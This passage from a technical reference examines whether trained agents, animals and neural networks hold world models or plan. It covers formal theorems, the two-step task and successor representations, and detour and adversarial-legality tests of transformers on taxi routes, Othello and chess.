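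More surprisingly, an agent that sees only part of the state, or nothing useful at all, must still encode the transition probabilities if it does well enough on these goals. Even when every state looks the same, the agent can do well by choosing the right bet on its first move and then wandering at random. The goals have no deadline, so it will eventually take action a in state s as often as the bet requires. It needs knowledge only to choose the bet.

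Cifuentes admits that the result is counterintuitive and attributes it to two features of the setup. First, the goals refer to true states that the agent can't see, so it may achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that couldn't tell any states apart could be optimal without knowing the transitions. Second, the setup doesn't reward speed, and the theorem might be false if it did.

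### Adapting to a changed environment

So far the goals have varied while the environment stayed the same. An earlier theorem covers changes to the environment, such as the new wall in the grid. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and how strongly, so it can be used to predict the effect of changing one of them.

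The agent learns which change has occurred and must then choose well without retraining. The proof again relies on finding the point where the agent's decision switches, here by mixing possible changes in different proportions. In almost all environments, enough of these switching points determine the whole causal model. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall.

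The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already been treated. Suppose the treatment lowers fever. A doctor who knows only that fever and infection go together might conclude that the ward has few infections, but one who knows that infection causes fever would not.

Predicting the effect of interfering with a variable requires more knowledge than planning for new goals does. If two variables change in the same time step, the transition function gives the probability of each combination of values but usually doesn't show which variable influences the other. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with such a function could plan perfectly for any goal and still not know the effect of interfering with one of the variables.

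The causal theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnosis. This excludes navigation, although Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with interference in every relevant variable, but the agent is told what has changed, just as the grid planner was when somebody deleted the blocked connection from its map. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) observes that these proofs all extract a model by varying an explicit label for the task or environment. An agent without the label has to infer its situation from experience, so that information must be in its memory.

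### Could a table pass?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made a claim of this kind, the good regulator theorem, in a paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." Richens and his coauthors object in both papers that the proof establishes much less. It shows, under strong assumptions, that the best regulator can be a deterministic policy, and Conant and Ashby then count that policy as the model. The policy could take the same action in every state, so an agent that always moves right along a corridor would count as containing a model of the corridor.

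The 2025 theorem is a great improvement because it yields numerical predictions of what the environment will do. But it shows only that the policy encodes a model. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show how the agent uses the model, or whether the agent plans with it.

Cifuentes's random wanderer suggests an agent that would satisfy the proof without planning. The agent stores which bet to choose for every transition and every k. After its first move, it wanders at random until the bet is settled. No agent can do better on the goals used in the proof, and the extraction method recovers the transition function as accurately as it would from a planner. Yet this agent never compares the consequences of its moves, so it would reach the goal on the nine-cell grid only by chance.

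One objection is that the table would be impossibly large. The theorem as stated covers *all* goals up to depth n, and by Cifuentes's count their number grows as 2 to the power of 2^(n × states × actions). For the nine-cell grid with four moves and n = 3, that number has more than 10³¹ digits. Many of these goals are the same goal described differently, but removing the duplicates would still leave far too many to store, so a finite agent that met this condition could not have a separate entry for each goal.

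But the proof doesn't use all those goals. It needs only about N bets for each transition. In the 20-state environment, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With 50 attempts per bet, the wanderer needs about 100,000 stored answers of one bit each, which would fit in a file of 13 kilobytes. (The 72-entry table for the grid is smaller still, but it has no entries for bets, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.)

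The wanderer's table can also shrink much further. For each transition, its answers are "high" up to some value of k and "low" from then on, so it need only store the value where they switch. That value divided by 50 is roughly P. The compressed table is a list of transition probabilities, so it clearly represents the dynamics, and the wanderer's choice of bet depends on it. For the wanderer, then, the answer to the second and third of the four questions from the start of this reference is yes, at least for bets. The answer to the fourth, whether it compares courses of action, is no.

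Size limits therefore rule out a table of every answer, but they don't prove that an agent plans. An agent that could handle any goal, including goals chosen after its training, would have to compute its answers from something much smaller than a list of them. Planning is the obvious way to do that, but nobody has proved that it is the only way. The robot controllers that reached for missing salad dressing are also far from being able to handle any goal.

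Richens and colleagues go further in their discussion, concluding that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. They have proved this under their assumptions if it means that a general agent's behavior must carry information about the dynamics. The proof doesn't show that developers should build an explicit model, since model-free learning might produce the required policy by itself. They also infer that the model must be encoded in the agent's activations. This inference needs care, because recovering even one probability takes many questions, and the activations during any single run might contain only enough information to answer the question at hand.

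### A preference for simple solutions

Training may favor a world model because it is simpler than the alternatives, even where a lookup table would fit. In *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) work out when this would be true. They define a world model as a representation of the hidden variables that generated the data, so their definition covers state but not dynamics. Data alone can't settle whether a network has learned the true variables, because any set of hidden variables has scrambled versions that fit the observations equally well.

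They measure simplicity by writing every variable as +1 or −1, so that every function becomes a sum of products. The degree of a function is the number of variables in its longest product. For instance, the product of three switches shows whether an odd number of them are off, so that function has degree 3. If a network computes its answer in stages, they add up the degrees of the stages.

With a single task, going through the hidden variables is never simpler than computing the answer directly, so a preference for simplicity gives no reason to expect a world model. With many tasks, the representation adds complexity only once and can simplify every task that uses it. If there are d hidden variables, using the representation is simpler overall whenever the total saving in complexity exceeds d². With ten variables and a saving of 2 per task, 51 tasks are enough. Hubinger and colleagues made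 a similar argument from task diversity, but about search.

A shared representation still might not be the true one. If every possible task is equally likely, all representations that keep the necessary information lead to equally complex solutions on average. But if tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables are even slightly more common, then as the number of tasks grows, the simplest solution recovers those variables, up to their order and sign. The proof requires a few tasks simple enough to reveal hidden variables directly, though Zhang and colleagues suspect this condition is often unnecessary.

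They also prove that the difference can matter off-distribution. In their setup, training includes only cases where few of the hidden variables are −1, while the test includes all cases. For some tasks, both kinds of solution are perfect in training, but the simplest direct solution has a mean squared error above 1 on the test. That is worse than always answering 0, which would give an error of exactly 1 because the right answers are all +1 or −1. The solution that uses the hidden variables makes no errors. The result holds only for tasks that become much simpler in terms of those variables.

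What counts as simple also depends on how the network is built. Networks made of ReLU units, which compute straight lines with a bend, can fit a curve closely within the range of their training data and still go wrong outside it. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of these units with ones that either square their input or pass it through unchanged, and the networks extended the curves much better. A similar change to a transformer roughly halved its error in predicting the motion of objects with unfamiliar speeds and sizes, even though both versions had fitted the training data almost perfectly.

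These theorems describe the simplest solution, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real training is messier. These results still give a good reason to expect networks trained on many related tasks to represent the state of their world. The setup contains no actions, so the theorems give no reason to expect those networks to represent how actions change that state.

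## Tests from animal learning, and habits that pass them

The method of Richens and colleagues works only on an agent that accepts goals on request, so it can't be used on rats. Psychologists used a simpler test to find out whether a rat has a model of its maze or has just learned to repeat the turns that led to food. They changed one thing after training and watched whether the rat adjusted before it had a chance to relearn.

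### Changing the reward

In experiments by Hugh Blodgett in 1929, and later by Edward Tolman, rats wandered through a maze that contained no food and showed no sign of improving. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) write in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* that when food appeared at the end of the maze 3 to 11 days later, these rats had a clear advantage over rats that had never explored the maze and found food there from the start. Tolman called this *latent learning* and argued that the rats had formed a "cognitive map". A rat that learned only by repeating rewarded turns should have gained nothing from the days without food.

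Tolman also tested whether rats would take shortcuts they had never used, or detours around a blocked passage. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) sorts such experiments into those that change rewards and those that change transitions. In both kinds, a planner that learns about the change only at the spot where it happened can choose correctly from anywhere in the maze on the first attempt. An agent that stores a single value for each place has to walk the routes again first.

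Outcome devaluation applies the same idea to a pair of levers. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the standard version. An animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavor and a second lever for pellets of another. Away from the levers, the experimenter then makes one flavor unpleasant by pairing it with illness. When the animal returns, the levers no longer deliver pellets, so it can't learn during the test that one of them leads to the unpleasant flavor. An animal that represents which pellet each lever produces should avoid the lever for that flavor, while one that has stored only how rewarding each lever used to be should press both equally. Psychologists call the second behavior a *habit*.

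Animals usually pass this test at first but can fail it after long training, though they press the levers competently throughout. Lesion studies suggest that the mechanism changes. Russek and colleagues report that damage to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, stops rats from adjusting to devaluation, while rats with damage to a neighboring part keep adjusting even after long training.

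### Knowing where you usually end up

Latent learning and devaluation tests both change the value of an outcome but not the transitions between states. An agent can therefore pass both without searching ahead if it has stored which states it usually reaches. The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, stores this information in a table. For each pair of states, the table records how many times the agent can expect to visit the second after starting in the first, with later visits counting for less.

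Let T be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the agent's usual policy, I the identity matrix, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. Then the table is

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹,

and if R lists the reward in each state, the values of the states are V = MR.

Take a corridor with three states, where the agent always moves from the start to the middle to the end, and then stops. With γ = 0.9, M is:

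| From | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If food worth 10 lies at the end, the three states are worth 8.1, 9 and 10. Suppose the food then spoils and is worth only 2. Once the agent learns this, it can compute the new values (1.62, 1.8 and 2) with one multiplication, without walking the corridor again.

Next, suppose the food is restored and the passage from the middle to the end is blocked. The agent discovers the block while standing in the middle, so the middle row becomes 0, 1, 0 and the middle's value correctly falls to 0. But the start row still has 0.81 in its last column, so the start is still worth 8.1 when it should be worth nothing. Given a choice between a sure reward of 5 and entering the corridor, the agent would enter the corridor. A planner that stored T would change one entry, recompute the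 values, and take the 5.

Russek and colleagues simulated both situations in grid versions of Tolman's mazes. The agent with the successor representation went straight to a newly placed reward but headed for the barrier in the detour task. A model-free agent that could look one step ahead failed both tests. Adjusting the settings doesn't fix these failures, because the agents don't store the information they need. Russek and colleagues also describe a version that stores T and recomputes M before each decision. This version is more flexible but takes more computation.

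M depends on the policy the agent was following when it learned, which fits an old result from rats. Rats learn faster if their unrewarded exploration ends where food will later appear than if the experimenter removes them from arbitrary places. Menezes and colleagues tested simulated agents that used a neural-network version of the successor representation, giving them 50 unrewarded trials followed by 50 rewarded ones. The agents showed latent learning, and exploration that ended at the future goal helped most.

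Latent learning is therefore good evidence that an animal has learned something about its maze without reward, but weak evidence that it plans. Detours are a harder test. Later sections cover detour tests in trained networks and LoCA, a retraining test that follows Tolman's logic.

### The two-step task

Devaluation provides only a few informative trials per animal. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a task meant to distinguish planning from habit on every trial. The subject first chooses action A or action B. A leads to state *a* on 70% of trials and to state *b* on the other 30%, while B does the reverse. In each state the subject chooses between two further actions, each rewarded with a probability that drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

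The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose every value starts at 0.5, a reward counts as 1, and learning moves a value halfway toward the latest result. The subject chooses A, happens to land in *b*, and gets a reward.

- A habit raises the value of the action that came before the reward. A is now worth 0.75 and B is still worth 0.5, so the subject should repeat A.
- A planner raises the value of the state where the reward occurred, so *b* is now worth 0.75. A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. The subject should switch to B, which usually leads to *b*.

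The same reasoning gives each agent's tendency in all four cases:

| Last trial | Habit | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

The right-hand column shows the pattern characteristic of a planner. Researchers measure it as an interaction, in which the effect of a reward on the next choice depends on the kind of transition that preceded the reward.

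Akam and colleagues simulated both agents for 100,000 trials each. In the original task, the habit earned a reward on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%, a difference well within chance. Rewards in this task depend so much on luck that planning earns no more reward than the habit. People will plan anyway if somebody explains the task to them, but animals often give up on a complicated strategy that brings no benefit.

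Researchers who work with animals therefore want a version of the task that rewards planning. In the version Akam and colleagues studied, common transitions occur 80% of the time and each second state offers only one action. One second state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. The habit was rewarded on 59.4% of trials and the planner on 64.9%. An agent that always knew which state was better would be rewarded on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

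But in this version the simple habit also shows the planner's signature. When the habit strongly prefers one action, that action is usually correct. A correct choice leads to either a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one on 80% of trials, compared with 20% for an incorrect choice. Those two outcomes therefore tend to occur when the agent already had a strong preference, and it repeats its choice because of that preference, not because of the transition. When the analysis includes a term for whether the last choice was correct, the signature disappears for the habit but remains for the planner, though it is about a third weaker.

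### A habit with four entries

Akam and colleagues then built an agent that passes even the corrected analysis. They call it "reward-as-cue", because it treats the last trial's result as a cue for the next choice. Once trained, it follows this table:

| State reached on the last trial | Reward? | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Yes | A |
| *a* | No | B |
| *b* | Yes | B |
| *b* | No | A |

If the agent chooses A, lands in *b* by a rare transition and gets a reward, it follows the third row and switches to B. If it gets no reward, it follows the fourth row and stays with A. The planner makes the same choices, but the table contains no information about where A and B lead. The agent learns the four entries by ordinary model-free learning, and they remain correct when the good and bad states swap.

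It also has an incentive to learn them. The table picks the better action 80% of the time, except on the first trial after a swap, so it yields a reward on about 60.4% of all trials, slightly more than the simple habit does. An animal trained for weeks, or a network trained for millions of trials, has plenty of chances to find such a rule.

A second agent, the "latent-state" agent, does better by remembering more. It assumes that either *a* or *b* is currently the good state and tracks the probability of each. Starting from even odds, one reward in *b* raises the probability that *b* is good to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94%. The agent also allows for a small chance that the good state switches after each trial. It then follows a fixed rule of choosing A if *a* is probably the good state and B if *b* is. Its earnings did not differ significantly from the planner's.

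The latent-state agent has a world model in one sense, since it represents a hidden fact about its environment and uses that fact to choose actions. But it doesn't represent where its actions lead or compare their consequences.

### Telling the candidates apart

A behavioral signature rules out only the alternatives it was designed to rule out. The two-step task was designed to rule out a habit that strengthens whatever action came before a reward, and it does so if the data are analyzed properly. Ruling out the two newer alternatives requires further tests.

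The reward-as-cue agent is easier to distinguish from the planner than the latent-state agent is. A lagged regression estimates how much the events of each earlier trial affect the current choice. This influence fades gradually over several trials for the planner but stops after one trial for the reward-as-cue agent. The latent-state agent's memory also fades gradually, so its results look much like the planner's.

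Model fitting can separate the latent-state agent from the planner. Akam and colleagues fitted each candidate model to every simulated agent's choices and compared how probable each model made them. For both agents, the model that had generated the choices fitted them best. However, the differences were small, and the simulations were far longer than most experiments, in which a person usually completes about 200 trials. Real subjects may also mix strategies or use one that the comparison doesn't include.

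Akam and colleagues think this doesn't undermine most of the human research, because people do few trials and know the task's structure beforehand. They are less sure about people who have practiced a lot. After extra training, people's choices still look planned even when they are doing a demanding second task, as might happen if a latent-state rule had replaced planning.

A third approach is to change the task so that the rival strategies stop working. If A begins to lead mostly to *b*, a reward in *b* is a reason to choose A, and an agent using the four-entry table picks the worse action 80% of the time until it relearns the table. A planner only has to revise its transition probabilities. The latent-state agent could in principle adapt by tracking four hidden situations instead of two, so reversing the transitions makes that strategy more complicated but doesn't rule it out.

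Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021), in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, ran this version with 17 mice over 230,237 trials. Mice behaved very differently in it than in a version with fixed transitions, which suggests that fixed transitions encourage other strategies. The mice tended to repeat a choice after a reward and after a common transition, but their next choice did not show the usual signature of a planner.

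That is only weak evidence against planning, because a planner that is still learning the transitions has reason to repeat its choice after a common transition, which confirms that the action leads where it expected. Simulated planners showed this effect strongly and simulated habits showed very little of it. The model that best fitted the mice combined planning with habit. So changing a task to exclude one rival explanation can also change the behavior that planning produces, and researchers have to work out the new pattern by simulation before they can look for it.

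The study also found that neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, predicted which state an action would lead to. The mice needed this region to learn from transitions but not to repeat rewarded actions. This is better evidence for two mechanisms than the mice's choices alone.

### Networks that show the planner's pattern

*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known use of the two-step task on an artificial network. Wang and colleagues used a standard model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next in its activations. In their version of the task, each first action led to its usual state 75% of the time. One state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and which state had the higher probability changed at random between episodes of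 ten trials. The network received its last action and reward as inputs. Its weights were frozen during testing, so it could adapt to a new episode only through its activations.

Its choices showed the planner's signature clearly. When the researchers withheld the reward input, it performed at chance.

The experiment shows that the name of a training algorithm doesn't determine what kind of strategy the trained network will use. Model-free training produced a network that adapted within a few trials, without changing its weights, and took account of where each reward occurred.

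This result doesn't show that the network planned. The transition probabilities never changed, so the network only had to work out which state was more likely to give a reward in the current episode. It could do that with a running tally, adding one for each reward in the first state or failure in the second, subtracting one for the other two results, and choosing the action that usually leads to the first state whenever the total is positive. No planner could do better, because every trial is equally informative whatever the network chooses. Wang and colleagues suspect that their network uses something like this latent-state strategy, citing Akam, Costa and Dayan. Reversing the transitions within an episode would have been a much harder test.

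Tolman's shortcuts raise the same problem. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small transformer to choose the best move in a 5×5 grid after reading a record of earlier exploration. In new grids, where every location had an unfamiliar code, the transformer took shortcuts in over 60% of tests, often through cells that were not in the record. An agent choosing moves at random took shortcuts in 2%. A psychologist watching a rat do this would probably conclude that the rat had a map and used it to plan.

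Half of that conclusion seems to be right. Fang and Rajan could read both the agent's location and the direction of the goal from the network's activations. But when they blocked the network's access to its memories of the cells between the agent and the goal, it still chose correctly. They conclude that it computes the angle to the goal and moves that way. This works well in an open grid, where nothing stands in the way.

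In branching mazes, the same kind of network instead marked the memories that lay on the path from the entrance to the reward, apparently by linking them backward from the reward, and looked up the mark when it had to move. Fang and Rajan say that this is neither standard model-free learning nor planning, since the network doesn't trace a route when it decides. Whether it counts as planning depends on the definition. Sutton and Barto count learning from simulated experience as planning, so they might well include assembling a route in advance. Bush and colleagues' definition requires the agent to evaluate plans by predicting their consequences, and nobody has shown that this network does so.

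### Language models

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) gave the two-step task to 35 language models as a story about trading with aliens on two planets. It scored each model's "model-basedness" by the interaction between reward and transition on the previous trip. GPT-4 scored well above the average person. When five models were told to step back and identify the relevant principles before answering, their average score more than doubled.

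Those models are old, but the measure's weakness doesn't depend on the model. The four-entry table would also get a high score. A language model that reads a list of past trips could follow the same rule, "go where the last treasure was, and avoid the planet that gave you junk", without using the transition probabilities. The score can't distinguish this from planning because it depends only on the last trip.

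*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines Centaur, a language model trained to predict human choices in psychology experiments. The paper argues that solving the two-step task requires an internal representation of the transition structure, along with incremental learning and memory. That claim is too strong if solving the task means earning more than a simple habit does, or producing the planner's signature, because the reward-as-cue agent does both without representing the transition structure.

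Recent results on latent learning conflict, partly because researchers disagree about what the term means. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the models' own answers to mathematics problems, without checking whether the answers were right. This raised one Llama model's average score from 9.4% to 22.3%. Adding rewards afterward raised it to 41.3%, compared with 40.6% for a model that had received rewards throughout. Across six models, the two-stage training beat training with rewards throughout by 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points.

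The resemblance to Tolman's rats is superficial, because the rats learned the layout of a maze, while these models saw no new environment to learn. The proof that the method helps assumes that a model already leans toward better answers. If it does, training on its own output can simply strengthen that tendency. Some of the early gain could also come from learning the expected answer format.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, stay much closer to the original. Their agents learned to navigate to 15 of the 20 objects in each maze and passed the other five many times on the way. When the researchers named one of those five as the goal, the agents did poorly, and some of their successes probably came from wandering around. The agents did better when the researchers gave them records of relevant past episodes, but still much worse than on the familiar goals.

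The same thing happened with text. Transformers learned codebooks that translate one set of symbols into another. They could recite a codebook's definition and could encode a message when the definition was in context. Without the definition in context, they almost always failed to encode symbols they had seen only in the definition. They had stored the information but couldn't use it for a task it hadn't been connected to in training.

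A failed test can therefore mislead as easily as a passed one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an agent that keeps failing to reach a goal may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it, so it combines behavioral tests with probes of the agent's activations.

What an agent does during training may matter as much as whether it gets a reward. Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained copies of the GPT-2 language model on paths through grids. The copy that learned to predict random walks developed an internal coordinate system, and by its middle layers it no longer needed the list of past moves. The copies that learned to produce shortest paths relied on that list in every layer. As in Tolman's rats, the map developed through aimless exploration. Here the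 evidence comes from interventions on the network, which can show how it tracks its position even when its answers can't.

Larger models may store something more like a set of links than a map. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) found that models with more than about ten billion parameters could infer relationships that nobody had stated. The models mostly stored relationships between pairs of items and combined them when a question required it, instead of placing every item in a single coordinate system. That is closer to storing T than M. The researchers could also implant "false memories" by altering the stored links, which changed the models' answers in predictable ways.

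## Detours and adversarial games

Tolman blocked a passage and watched to see whether a rat found a way around it. Researchers can test a trained network on thousands of such detours and search for the ones that hurt its performance most.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi trips in Manhattan. Each example named a starting intersection and a destination, then listed the compass direction of every street segment along the way. The networks learned to predict the next direction and never saw a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

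Three networks were each trained on a different kind of route: the shortest route for each trip, the shortest route after the length of each street was randomly changed to imitate traffic, or a random walk. On new trips, all three produced legal routes 96% to 99% of the time. The one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route on 97% of trips.

The models also passed the usual tests for a world model. The next turn they ranked most likely was almost always legal, and a linear probe could decode the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time.

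Vafa and colleagues argue that the next-turn test is too easy. They prove that a network has recovered the rules if it is right about every possible next step in every situation, but a network that is *almost* always right may have recovered nothing. In their example, a version of Connect-4, players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random without looking at the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of states.

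Looking further ahead exposes such a program. Suppose each column holds six disks. One game has begun with two disks in column 1, and another with three. Every column is still open in both games, so the next move can't tell them apart. But four more disks fit into column 1 in one game and not in the other. Vafa and colleagues built two metrics on this idea:

- *Distinction* compares two histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations, like the four disks above, that the network accepts after one history and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the network's own distinguishing continuations that really are legal after one history and illegal after the other.
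- *Compression* compares two histories that lead to the same state, such as "column 1, column 2" and "column 2, column 1". The network should accept exactly the same continuations after both.

A network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every step more than a 1% probability. The program that ignores the board accepts everything, so it scores perfectly on compression and gets zero for distinction recall. A program that treated every history as a separate case could do the reverse. The taxi networks scored as follows, where 1 is perfect:

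| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

So about half the time, even the best network failed to treat two routes to the same intersection as equivalent when they had the same destination. When the researchers checked only the next turn, its compression score was 100%.

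These scores are somewhat harsh. One mismatch among 30 sampled continuations fails a compression test. The 1% threshold is also a problem for the networks trained on shortest routes, because that training tends to push the probability of a roundabout turn close to zero even if the network represents the street. A low score could therefore come from either a bad map or training that favors short routes.

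Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a map from each network's routes. They sampled 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections, and a program then drew a map from them, using real streets wherever it could and inventing one only when a route made no sense otherwise. For the network trained on random walks, the map included streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. Random errors don't explain this, because when the researchers corrupted correct routes at the network's own error rate, the program drew a map much closer to Manhattan's.

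The drawing relies on the assumption that an illegal turn comes from a false street. A driver with a perfect map who had lost track of the car's position would also make illegal turns, and the program would draw those as false streets too. So the fault could lie in the representation of the state or of the dynamics, and we can't tell which from the routes alone.

### What a detour does

At each step of the detour test, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's chosen direction with a random legal one, always leaving a legal way to reach the destination. The test doesn't depend on a threshold or a drawing. The table gives the share of trips the networks still completed legally.

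| Training routes | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest training routes averaged about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of trips contain no detour. Almost exactly that share of trips succeeded in the 1% column, so a single detour was usually enough to make this network fail.

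The network trained on random walks did far better, even when the researchers always replaced its choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. It completed 93% of trips when they did this at half the steps, and 51% when they did it at three quarters of them. But detours were much more familiar to this network because its training routes already wandered.

It also had about 17 times as many parameters as the network trained on shortest routes, and far more training data. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained on routes with traffic was just as large and had ten times as much data as the shortest-route network, yet handled detours no better.

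Variety in the training data probably matters more. Ghosh (2026) points out in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* that if demonstrators always do the same thing in the same situation, a model fitted to their behavior can't separate the rules of the environment from the demonstrators' habits. When Ghosh mixed random actions into the demonstrations, the resulting models were much better at predicting how unfamiliar policies would fare, with errors up to 100 times smaller for adversarial policies.

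Othello, a board game, shows the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues tested one network trained on championship games and another trained on synthetic games. Both did well on the usual tests, but the championship network scored 0.00 on compression and the synthetic one 0.98. With random detours at 10% of moves, the championship network completed 5% of games legally and the synthetic one 97%. (A later section covers experiments that edit the board inside Othello networks.)

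Vafa and colleagues conclude that generative models "can perform impressive tasks with incoherent world models", and that this incoherence makes them fragile on other tasks. They claim that the networks' world models are incoherent, not that the networks have none. A 2026 reanalysis examined the internals of the taxi network, and a later section compares the two sets of findings.

### Opponents that play only legal moves

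Random detours are a fairly easy test because they don't target the network's weak points. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained networks to continue chess games from the list of moves so far, then replaced random detours with opposing programs that make only legal moves but try to provoke an illegal reply.

Their standard is *soundness*. Let W(s) be the set of legal moves after a sequence of moves s, and m(s) the move the network chooses. The network is sound if

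m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal sequence s that has a legal continuation.

A single illegal move disproves soundness, so no probability threshold is needed. Soundness also requires less than full recovery of the rules, since a network could be sound while ignoring most legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity chose this weaker standard because no method is guaranteed to learn the exact rules from examples alone, even for quite simple languages, whereas a sound network is at least possible in theory.

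Twenty-four networks were trained, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training objectives. Three sets contained random legal games, and three contained games played by people or chess programs. The objectives were to predict the next move or to predict all legal moves at once, each with and without an added probe trained to report the board. None of the networks was sound.

The next table shows the results for the network trained on 10 million random games to predict the next move. It played 1,000 games against each opponent, and every game started from an opening in its training data.

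| How the opponent chooses among its legal moves | Games in which the network then moved illegally |
|---|---|
| The move the network ranks highest | 17% |
| The move the network ranks lowest | 52% |
| The move that makes the board read by a probe most wrong | 54% |
| At random | 67% |
| The move after which the network gives most probability to some illegal reply | 97% |

On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the larger sets moved legally between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. At those rates, a player who makes 70 moves would move illegally at least once in 1% to 16% of games. When only one side played randomly, one network made an illegal move in 67% of games, although it had trained only on random games. Chess has so many positions that almost any game soon reaches a new one.

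The strongest opponent looks one reply ahead for errors by the network, and it found far more of them than random play did. Picking the network's lowest-ranked move, as Vafa and colleagues did for their harsher detours, worked no better than random play. Passing a test against a weak opponent is therefore little evidence that a network is robust.

Networks trained on human games looked much sounder at first. Random play beat a network trained on 16 million games from the website Lichess only 11% of the time, and the strongest opponent beat it about 38% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity suspected this network was steering games back toward familiar positions, where it rarely makes mistakes. So they started it from positions reached by 60 random moves, 30 for each side. Random play then beat it in 50% of games, and the strongest opponent in 86%.

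Many of the networks also failed abruptly once a game ran longer than any in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't represent the board abstractly, independent of the game's length. That may be right, but the failure could also come from how the networks encode each move's place in the sequence. They follow the design of GPT-2, which learns a separate code for each place. Codes for places that never occurred in training remain untrained, and they could disrupt a network that had tracked the board well until then.

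### Whether the decoded board matters

A probe could read the board from these networks' activations, which raises the question of whether the networks use it to choose moves. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the decoded board has no causal role. They have four pieces of evidence:

1. Choosing moves to make the decoded board wrong was a poor way to provoke illegal moves. It worked less often than random play against the network in the table.
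2. Training a network to report the board as well as predict moves barely improved its soundness.
3. They computed which small changes to the final layer's activations would most affect the move prediction, and which would most affect the decoded board. The two directions were almost perpendicular in every network.
4. When the board-confusing opponent did succeed, the network's illegal move was usually illegal on the decoded board as well. For the network in the table, only 14% of the illegal moves would have been legal there. The probe often had the position right while the move was wrong.

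The last point matters most, because it shows that accurate information about the board was present and didn't prevent the error. But all four points concern a probe on the network's last layer, where most of the computation for choosing a move is already done. An earlier layer could have used the board to rule out moves and passed on only the result. The third point shows little more than that the final layer represents the two kinds of information separately, since two unrelated directions in a layer with 768 dimensions will be nearly perpendicular by chance.

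Balogh and Jelasity showed that a readable board doesn't guarantee legal play. They didn't edit the decoded board to see whether the moves changed, so "no causal role" is a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

### Tracking a game nobody would play

Training a network to predict moves does not directly reward it for tracking the board accurately. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) avoids this problem by training networks to report the board itself. After every move, the network must give the contents of all 64 squares, whose turn it is, which special moves remain available, and two move counters. An answer counts as correct only if all 75 parts are right.

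Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent designs, all trained on 10 million human games. They tested the models on new human games and on games of random legal moves, which soon reach positions that no sensible player would allow. Random games tend to run longer, so Walker and Lyons also made a set of random games cut to the lengths of human games.

| Network size | Human games | Random games of matching length |
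|---|---|---|
| About 17 to 21 million parameters | 99.85–99.94% | 92.51–98.06% |
| About 35 to 43 million parameters | 99.95–99.99% | 96.60–99.03% |

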